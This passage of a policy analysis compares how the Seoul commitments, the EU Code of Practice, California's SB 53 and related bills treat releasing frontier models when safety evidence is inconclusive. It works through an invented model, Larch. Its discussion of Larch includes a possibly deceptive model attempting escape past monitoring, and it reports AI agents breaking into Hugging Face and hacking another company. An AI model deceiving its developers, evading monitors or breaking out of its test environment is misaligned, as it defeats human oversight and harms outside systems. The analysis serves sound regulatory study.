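The index also found that four of the companies that did publish, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. These are four of the six companies in the top row of the table. The Seoul pledge has no exception for competition, although a company could try to rely on the clause that lets approaches change.

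### Wide reach, little force

The commitments' main merit is that they spread frameworks beyond the companies that invented them. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025 METR had added nine more companies, including Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. The commitments also made it normal to expect a company to say in advance what level of risk it would not accept. After Seoul, groups like The Midas Project could point out that a signatory without thresholds had broken a public promise, whereas earlier it would only have failed to adopt an idea from a few competitors.

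The companies that never signed provide little further evidence that signing led developers to publish frameworks. Among the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, five of the seven signatories had a framework, while neither of the two non-signatories, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had one. But both non-signatories are Chinese, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework either. DeepSeek and Alibaba might therefore not have published one even if they had signed.

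The main objection to the commitments is that the leading developers did not need them. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI had adopted one the same year, as its vice president Anna Makanju pointed out when she welcomed the commitments. Google DeepMind published its own days before the summit. The companies that the commitments did influence mostly had less advanced models, and some of their frameworks were thin, such as Cohere's, which has no capability thresholds.

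The lack of a penalty matters most for the companies that ignored the deadline. A watchdog gave them poor grades. The number of companies that had published frameworks stayed at twelve between March and December 2025, which suggests that the summit date put pressure on those willing to publish and that little pressure remained afterward. The commitments had some success in getting companies to write frameworks, but there is much less reason to think they would stop a company from releasing a model with unclear test results.

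Later voluntary pledges have not settled whether a developer may release a model when the evidence about its safety is inconclusive. At the February 2026 summit in India, companies made promises about data on how people use AI and about testing in more languages, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI agreed with the White House on independent audits and stronger internal controls. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

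Nine governments and nine companies signed the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. The declaration mentions the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork. The developers promise to have mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration has no rule for inconclusive evaluations. Mistral AI signed it, but Google, Meta and xAI did not.

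## What the EU Code of Practice requires before a model is placed on the market

Under Measure 4.2 of the EU Code's safety and security chapter, a company that has signed will proceed only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". A company that has not reached that conclusion has to wait, even if the reason is that it cannot tell whether its model is too dangerous. The Seoul text leaves open what a company should do in that case, and neither it nor SB 53 has a rule this strict. But under the Code the company draws the conclusion itself, by a standard it wrote, and no official has to agree before the model goes on the market.

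The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the final text and a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting.

### What the AI Act requires and what the Code adds

According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55(1) of the AI Act places four legal duties on providers of the most advanced models (a "provider" is a company that puts a model on the market). Providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. CSET considers this vague because it is unclear what "assess and mitigate" means in practice. None of the four duties expressly requires a provider to hold a model back until it has shown that the risk is acceptable, but the Code does.

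A systemic risk is, roughly, one that comes with the abilities of the most advanced models and could do large-scale harm across the EU. Signatories must always analyse four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks, and the manipulation of whole populations or powerful decision-makers. They must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.

The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. CSET describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators will assume that a company following the Code also complies with the Act. The Commission makes a more modest promise of less paperwork and more legal certainty. Either way, a company that signs gets the benefit only if it follows the Code.

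### The framework and the full assessment

A signatory that wants to release a model in the EU first needs a framework (Measure 1.1). For each of the four specified risks, the framework must define measurable systemic risk tiers, the Code's version of capability thresholds, including at least one that the model has not reached. The signatory also outlines the safeguards that each tier calls for, and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached.

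Under Measure 4.1, the company must also justify how its use of the tiers ensures that the risk is acceptable. The Seoul commitments asked companies to explain how they chose their thresholds, but not why a model that stays within them is safe enough. Buhl and colleagues considered this second explanation essential to a safety case.

Suppose Larch's developer sets its first biology tier at a 5% success rate on a dangerous laboratory task, and its first loss-of-control tier at a model's ability to copy itself to outside servers and keep running there without human help.

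Measure 1.2 then requires the company to run lighter tests throughout the model's life and a full assessment at least once before the model goes on the market. The company chooses in advance when to run the lighter tests, for example each time training has used a certain amount of computing power. In the full assessment, it identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If it decides they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

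In the full assessment, the Code requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. The first team to test GPT-4 Turbo on software flaws would probably have failed this standard, because it missed most of the model's ability. Testers must also try to minimise the risk that the model hides what it can do. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent outsiders must test the model too, unless it qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. If the company found nobody, it must count the missing outside tests as extra uncertainty.

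The company then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is (Measure 3.4). It must use state-of-the-art methods, but it can give the result as a number, a range or words. One of the Code's examples pairs the probability "unlikely" with the impact "high". A 10% chance and a 0.1% chance could both be called unlikely, so the AI Office may learn little from such an estimate about the risk the company has decided to accept.

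### Going ahead only if the risk is acceptable

Larch fails all 30 trials in the biology tests, but its true success rate could still be above the 5% tier. Under Measure 4.1, the company must include a safety margin when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for weak testing, improvements in the model after the assessment, and safeguards that people or the model might get around. The Code's glossary also lists large enough samples and statistical power as signs of a sound evaluation.

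A company that read 30 failures as "below 5%" would therefore ignore uncertainty that the margin is supposed to cover. It should either run more trials or treat Larch as having reached the tier and add that tier's safeguards. Reaching a tier does not by itself make the risk unacceptable, but the company's case for release then depends on those safeguards.

The wording of Measure 4.2 supports this reading. When the risks are "not determined to be acceptable", a signatory must act, for example by keeping the model off the market, restricting access or adding safeguards. This applies to a company that is still unsure as well as one that has found a danger. Unlike the "only if" in the Seoul text, the condition applies to every decision to proceed, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold.

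The Code is much less clear about how sure the company has to be. The safety margin must be "appropriate", but the text specifies neither its size nor a confidence level. The company can therefore choose the confidence level, and that choice determines whether 59 straight failures are enough to put Larch below the biology tier. One of the Code's recitals, which are introductory statements of principle, invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, but it doesn't set a margin or confidence level either. The only practical step it derives from the principle is to consider current trends when identifying risks.

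Measure 4.2 also covers development and use, including a company's own use of its model. The rule is weaker here in practice, because the full assessment has a fixed deadline only before market entry. Lighter tests during training can lead to an earlier full assessment, but the company decides when to run them and how to respond to the results. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the Act may apply even to models they never release publicly. If so, a company could have legal duties for a model that never reaches the deadline for a full assessment.

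### A loss-of-control risk that nobody can rule out

Larch's other problem is harder because the Code lets a company write a valid loss-of-control tier without mentioning misalignment. The Code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it lists misalignment and deception among the possible causes. The tiers for this risk must describe what the model can do, but they don't have to cover its propensities, meaning what it tends to do.

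Suppose the company cannot rule out that Larch is able to copy itself and keep running. Larch passes a test for deception, which, as in the earlier Bayesian example, still leaves a chance of about 9% that it is deceptive. It cannot show that Larch is aligned, but it can argue that its monitoring would stop a misaligned model. If a deceptive Larch would make one serious attempt to escape, and monitoring stops 95% of such attempts, the remaining risk is:

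0.09 × 0.05 = 0.0045, or 0.45%

Whether this is acceptable depends on the company's criterion. With a limit of 1%, Larch passes. With a limit of 0.25%, the level of existential risk that Greenblatt treated as tolerable, it fails. The safety margin can change the answer as well:

| Share of attempts that monitoring stops | Remaining risk | Limit of 1% | Limit of 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, the company's best estimate | 0.45% | Release | Hold back |
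| 90%, with a small margin | 0.9% | Release | Hold back |
| 80%, with a larger margin | 1.8% | Hold back | Hold back |

Two signatories with the same evidence about Larch could make opposite decisions and both cite the Code in support. A third could avoid the calculation by calling an escape "unlikely" and stating in its framework that it accepts unlikely events where monitoring is in place.

Appendix 3.3 of the Code gives the best protection against a convenient estimate. It requires companies to test their safeguards, including against deliberate attack, and the more a release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thorough the tests must be. The case for Larch depends almost entirely on monitoring. If nobody has tested the monitoring against a model that is trying to defeat it, the 95% is a guess, and the company has no good basis for finding the risk acceptable. On a strict reading,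 the company then can't place Larch on the market, even though nobody has shown that anything is wrong with it.

### The Model Report

Measure 7.2 requires the company to submit a Model Report with "a detailed justification" of its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and an explanation of the safety margins it used. The report must also describe how the company made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

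Measure 7.2 requires the company to state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For Larch, one condition might be that a new kind of attack gets past the monitoring in more than 10% of attempts. If that happens, Measure 7.6 requires the company to update the report and repeat the full assessment. Serious incidents, new tools for the model and better testing methods can also require an update. The stated conditions give outsiders something to check later, which an ordinary announcement that a model is safe does not. But a company can reduce the chance of having to update the report by choosing conditions that are vague or unlikely to occur.

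The report must also describe every test result relevant to the risks, compare the risks with and without safeguards, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. It gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them.

The main deadlines are as follows:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
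| The company approves its framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before market entry |
| The AI Office gets access to the framework | Within five business days of approval |
| The company completes the full assessment | Before market entry |
| The AI Office gets the Model Report | By market entry, or up to 15 business days later if it accepts an interim report |
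| The company updates the report after deliberately changing the model | Before it offers the changed version |
| The company updates the report for other reasons | Within "a reasonable amount of time" |
| The company updates the report on its most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |

The company must write the Model Report before release, but under Measure 7.7 it can deliver the report on the day the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can provide an interim report and deliver the full version up to 15 business days late. The interim report must include the justification and any information about wider changes in the risk landscape, but it need not include the detailed test results. The Office could have the company's conclusion without most of the evidence for up to three weeks while the public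 is already using the model.

### Where the Code gives way

The Code falls between two of the four grades, a rule-out trigger and a full affirmative justification. It requires a written case about residual risk, not just about whether the model has a dangerous ability. But unlike the invented clause for full justification, it doesn't state a limit on risk or require the developer to get an independent reviewer's acceptance.

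CSET accepts that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, but argues that they cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release because they must define their criteria in advance. This is true of a company's first framework, but Measure 1.3 allows later updates "as appropriate", and the two-week deadline does not clearly apply to them. Larch's developer could raise its limit from 0.25% to 1% shortly before release if it recorded and explained the change and gave the AI Office access to the new version within five business days of approving it. The Office would see the change, but possibly only after Larch was on the market.

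*Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published that March, was firmer than the final Code because it asked companies to separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. Lexis+ (2025) reported that the draft also removed the key performance indicators, to give companies more room in how they met the Code's aims. The final text only requires companies to define risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and to explain how they keep the risk acceptable. No tier has to mean "do not release". When a model reaches the top tier, the company can define another one above it and argue that better safeguards are enough. The practical difference may be small, since companies would have drawn the line themselves under the third draft too, but an outsider could more easily have held them to a line marked "unacceptable".

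METR (2025) published a template framework that draws mainly on the final chapter, with example language and placeholders for companies to fill in. A template can supply the structure the Code requires, but each company still has to decide how much risk it will accept.

It is also unclear who inside the company makes that decision. Measure 8.1 separates the people responsible for a risk, such as a head of research, from those who monitor how the company manages it, but doesn't give the monitors a veto over release. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a legal analysis and a checklist for this measure, which it describes as the part of Commitment 8 most in need of clarification.

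#### Models that resemble earlier ones

If a company's model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, the company can skip the independent evaluation, the six-monthly updates and the published summary, but it must still decide that the risks are acceptable. To qualify, the new model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.

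This is reasonable for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. The weakness is that any model on the market before the Code was published can serve as the reference model, even if nobody ever judged its risks acceptable under the Code. The company must know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. That is rule-in wording, since missing evidence about the older model counts in its favour. Small increases in risk could also add up if a company compares each new model only with the one before it, although it would have to argue each time that the risk had not materially increased.

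#### Competitors with weaker safeguards

Some frameworks contain marginal-risk clauses, which let a company relax its safeguards if competitors release similarly capable models without adequate protection. Measure 4.2 has no such exception. The Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office, discussed these clauses in July 2026. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the Office stressed that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

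This restricts the clauses but still allows companies to have them. Suppose a rival releases a model as capable as Larch with no monitoring. Larch's developer could argue that its model now adds little to the total danger, and release it at a 1.8% risk that it would otherwise have rejected. The argument has some force if the rival's model gives criminals the same help with a cyberattack. It is much weaker for loss of control, because a second misaligned model adds another chance for something to go wrong.

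#### What the public can see

Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they can remove commercially sensitive information. CSET criticises this because it limits how far outsiders can examine a company's practices. Limited publication also makes compliance hard to judge from public documents. Mistral AI, which signed the Code, had not published a framework by June 2026, for example, but may have given one to the AI Office.

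### Can a justification fail?

Measure 7.2 imposes a burden of persuasion only if somebody can reject the company's justification, and nobody outside the company can do that before release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models even before release, but a company does not have to wait for an evaluation or any approval.

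After release, the AI Office can reject the company's reasoning, and the Code's text gives it some basis for doing so even when the company has met its own criteria. The company must justify those criteria, and its tiers and safety margin must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The Office could argue that a 1% chance of losing control of Larch is unacceptable whatever the framework states. The company would reply that the Code deliberately leaves it to decide what level of risk is acceptable. No public decision has yet settled this question.

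The Code therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer before release, but the developer also decides whether it has met that burden. The Office can make its own assessment later, when people already rely on the model. If the developer has published the weights, a recall would not retrieve copies others have downloaded.

### Signatories, Meta and xAI

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, and xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes the company's explanation that it "supports AI safety". Measure 4.2 is in that chapter, so it applies to xAI as it does to OpenAI and Google. xAI must show in another way that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

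Nine of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments are on the list, counting xAI, but no Chinese developer is. Many of the others listed are smaller companies, such as Aleph Alpha and Bria AI, and the safety chapter matters only for those with a model above the systemic-risk threshold. The AI Office also accepted that signatories might need time to carry out every measure, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

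Meta refused to sign the Code. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He has a point about Measure 4.2, since Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but does not expressly forbid them from releasing a model before they have found those risks acceptable. The drafters could answer that a duty to mitigate means little without some standard for how much mitigation is enough.

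A provider that has not signed the Code might show that it meets Article 55 by presenting its own framework, test results, security measures and incident procedures. It has no express duty to write the justification described in Measure 7.2, so it could in principle rely on a framework with rule-in wording. CSET expects the Code to indicate how much rigour the Commission wants from non-signatories too. If the Commission does use the Code this way, Meta would gain less from refusing to sign than the difference in legal duties suggests.

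Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The fines are for breaching the Act, not the Code itself. A signatory that ignores Measure 4.2 loses its simplest way of showing compliance, and the Commission would then have to decide whether the company had also broken Article 55. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

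The Commission's powers over the models themselves, in Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, could matter more. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

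By late November, the Commission was still gathering information. Its August requests had included extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler. It then asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. That question is directly relevant to a case like Larch's, where the company's whole justification depends on monitoring.

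The Office depends heavily on what companies tell it. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may give it other sources. In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called on the EU to strengthen its ability to verify companies' claims. In an open letter, which Uuk summarises, they pointed out that the most demanding obligations rest on the companies' own declarations, and asked the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations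 and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

The AI Office would need more staff to do that. Its evaluation unit had 36 when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the Code had called for 100 in the AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They wrote the chapter on the assumption that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, and warned that the Act's computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

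Even a larger Office would have trouble judging inconclusive evidence. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the Office enforces the rules using definitions that partly come from the companies. Companies decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, she writes, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Her criticism is slightly too broad, because signatories must keep track of their key decisions in assessing risk and show them to the Office on request. But the Code has no rule for when testing may stop. Larch's developer could end its biology tests after 59 failed trials because it had reached 95% confidence, or because a 60th trial might have succeeded, and the Office would have to ask to find out which.

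## What California's SB 53 requires, and the stronger standards proposed around it

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish how it decides whether a model is safe enough, and then to do what it published. The state can seek a fine if the developer breaks its own rules, but the law doesn't determine how strict those rules are, so a developer whose rules permit release on inconclusive evidence may release the model. SB 53 has no equivalent of Measure 4.2 of the EU Code, which lets a company proceed only once it has found the risk acceptable.

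### Which risks the law covers

Most of the duties depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk" in the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

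- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the scale of harm alongside these three kinds of conduct, as if any one of the four were enough, but the statute requires both the scale and one of the kinds of conduct. If criminals direct each step of a cyberattack and use a model only as an assistant, the attack falls outside the definition however much damage it does. The definition also leaves out the manipulation of whole populations, which signatories of the EU Code must analyse. The law also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from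 a source other than an AI model.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifies how much harm counts as catastrophic, but not how likely the harm must be. A "material" risk might be one in ten or one in 10,000. The law also does not prohibit developers from releasing a model that poses such a risk.

### What a large developer must write and publish

A large developer's framework must describe how it approaches ten subjects:

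- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting capability thresholds and assessing whether a model has reached them
- applying safeguards based on those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
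- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to serious incidents
- making sure that the company carries all of this out
- managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

SB 53 requires developers to "describe" their approach but lets them choose it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted in its July 2025 analysis that the bill did not prescribe particular standards for these plans.

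When a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report must include basic information such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put all this in the system card, the technical document that companies usually publish with a new model. The summaries need not include the number of trials or the reasons for deploying the model.

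| Document | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Review at least once a year | The public |
| Changed framework, with a justification | Within 30 days of a material change | The public |
| Transparency report | Before or at the same time as deployment | The public |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
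| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Office of Emergency Services |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

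The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim could still break the law.

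A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks its framework, fails to publish a required document or report an incident, or makes a forbidden statement. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause doesn't mention frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less, although they too must report incidents and avoid false statements.

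### The six questions

SB 53 requires a developer to summarise its assessments and their results, but not to show anything about how dangerous its model is. If the results are inconclusive, the law leaves the release decision to the developer's framework, even if that framework has no rule for such a case.

The developer must describe its general approach in a written framework and justify any change to it, but it can release a model without writing down why it considers that model safe enough.

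SB 53 imposes no duty specifically before training. The framework must describe a review before deployment or extensive internal use, but the quarterly summaries could reach the state well after a company starts using a model internally.

Under SB 53, the developer judges its own evidence. A court can decide whether the developer followed its framework, published what it had to and told the truth, but the law gives the court no standard for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. The law also provides no power to stop a release or withdraw a model.

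The statute expressly assigns a burden of proof only in its whistleblower protections. An employee who works on these risks and sues for retaliation must first show that reporting a danger or a violation contributed to the developer's action against them. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway. The legislature did not write a similar clause for releasing models.

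SB 53 therefore imposes a duty to disclose, the weakest of the four grades of burden of proof. But it also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so if a company has written a stricter rule into its framework, the law can make that rule enforceable.

### How a duty to keep one's word can bite

Suppose Larch, the invented model that failed all 30 of its biology trials, is going on sale in California without special safeguards. Whether this breaks the law depends on what the developer promised.

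| Invented promise in the framework | Does the release break it? |
|---|---|
| "We will add safeguards unless the 95% upper bound on the success rate is below 5%." | Yes, because the bound is about 9.5% |
| "We will add safeguards if the observed success rate reaches 5%." | No, because the observed rate is 0% |
| "We will consider safeguards where appropriate." | Almost certainly not, if the company considered them |

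In the first case, the Attorney General needs only the number of trials and the company's own promise, and doesn't have to prove that Larch is dangerous. Under the Seoul commitments, by contrast, breaking the same promise would only have done some damage to the company's reputation.

The Attorney General still has to learn about the breach. A transparency report could truthfully summarise Larch's results as "no successes" without revealing that there were only 30 trials. The whistleblower rules help because they let employees who assess these risks report a violation directly to the Attorney General. A large developer must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company.

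The ban on misleading statements can also apply to a company with a vague framework. Thirty failures support the statement "we saw no successes in 30 trials", but not "Larch cannot help anyone make a biological weapon". If the company published the second statement, it would have to argue that it was reasonable as well as sincere.

However, this gives companies a reason to promise less. The developer with the precise rule is the easiest to sue, even though its rule is the safest of the three, while the developer that promised only to "consider" safeguards faces little legal risk. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" throughout the frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so the law did not create the problem, but it gives companies a new reason to keep such wording. A company can also put its firmest promises in a voluntary document and write a separate compliance framework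 for the state.

The statute limits vagueness a little. The state can penalise a developer for failing to publish a "compliant document", and a framework that only mentioned careful judgement would probably not meet the requirement to describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds. A developer that replaces a precise promise with a vague one must also publish and justify the change, which gives critics something specific to challenge.

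But a developer has 30 days to publish a change to its rules. Larch's developer could loosen its rule on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new rule four weeks later. It would be taking a legal risk, because the old rule would still be on its website and the state could argue that the company had broken it or misled the public. The law would be clearer if a change took effect only when published.

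SB 53's small penalty is another weakness. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, so one release might produce several, but it would take hundreds to match the maximum fine that a company of about that size faces under the EU AI Act.

SB 53 leaves California's other laws in place, and they can offer stronger remedies. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an AI agent that had hacked another company, arguing that OpenAI was a "public nuisance" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He asked the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them.

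### SB 1047: from excluding a danger to reasonable care

SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required much more of developers. Its first version included a "positive safety determination". To make one, a developer would have had to reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or was close to having one, allowing a margin for safety and for later modifications. A developer that couldn't make this determination would have had to take specified precautions, including keeping the ability to shut the model down.

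This wording required precautions unless the developer could rule out the danger. Thirty failures would not let Larch's developer rule out a success rate above 5%, so the precautions would apply even though nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. The wording still did not require a full affirmative justification, because the developer assessed its own model and could go ahead with precautions if it failed to rule out the danger.

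Amendments removed the determination. According to the California Legislature's bill text, the final version instead required reasonable care and barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". Unlike SB 53, it set a standard for the risk itself, although courts would have had to interpret the general word "unreasonable".

The final version was less clear than the first about inconclusive evidence. If the state sued over Larch, it would ordinarily have to show that the risk was unreasonable, and the 30 failures would not settle whether it was. The company's conduct might matter more. A court could ask why the company stopped at 30 trials if a computer could have run another 29 in an afternoon.

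SB 1047 also required an independent audit every year from 2026. The version published by the California Legislature required a developer to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model was available and for five years afterward, and to give it to the Attorney General on request.

Newsom's veto message called for an approach "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to the Future of Privacy Forum. SB 53 was much narrower than the bill he vetoed, and it was cut further before it passed. An earlier draft included audits starting in 2030, but the legislature dropped them before the final vote, according to a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Another provision would have let the Attorney General update the law's main definitions. Under the final text, the state's Department of Technology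 instead recommends updates each year from 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act also lost its strictest clause. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This duty was stronger than SB 53's, but the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that the bill used a narrower standard of harm, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The bill might therefore have missed some unlikely catastrophes.

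Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments brought it close to SB 53 and removed the prohibition. In Larch's case, New York could have used the earlier text to challenge the decision to release the model, but under the amended act it would mainly examine whether the developer had published and followed its framework.

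Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits to the same general approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists Illinois and New York as states where SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks. How much an audit adds depends on what the auditor checks. An auditor who checks only whether Larch's developer followed its framework would find a breach of the precise promise in the table above, but not of the vague one. The auditor would need a standard from outside the framework to reject the vague promise itself.

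### California's new verifiers and the November 2026 proposals

California has begun to build outside checks on AI. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which provides for independent organisations to assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. He then ordered state agencies to implement both faster. The version of SB 813 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) considered in July would have created a state commission to set minimum and advanced safety standards.

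The two laws make it easier to find a qualified verifier, but they do not by themselves make SB 53 require developers to pass a safety test before release. On 18 November, the state published recommendations that could add that requirement. They came from a four-person expert group that Newsom convened after a series of incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state and "not companies themselves" should set baseline standards for all AI companies. Developers would also have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

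Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) lists further proposals. The state would license auditors and could revoke their licences. It might also assign auditors to companies, because auditors who depend on AI companies for work have a reason to please them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

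The best-known proposal would let officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. SB 53 lacks this remedy, but adding it would not change who bears the burden of proof before release, because officials would use it only after something had gone wrong. The baseline standards could change that burden if they required a developer to show that its model was below a stated limit before releasing it. A standard that required only 60 trials would still allow release whatever the results.

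None of these recommendations was law in early December. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to act quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". His promise did not include the baseline standards, which matter most for the burden of proof.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious proposals in Congress for regulating frontier models as of 4 December 2026. None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what a developer would have to do first.

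| Proposal | Before release | Who tests the model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The developer needs approval | Independent verification organisations | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | Government evaluators inside the company | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Revised bill, not passed |

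The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced in a release carried by Targeted News Service, is the closest of these to the drug rules described at the start. If a developer needs approval and the evidence is inconclusive, the regulator can keep the model off the market by withholding approval. How strict this is in practice would depend on the approval criteria, which could allow a regulator to approve Larch after 30 failures. Hashim and colleagues say the bill in effect formalises what the Trump administration already does.

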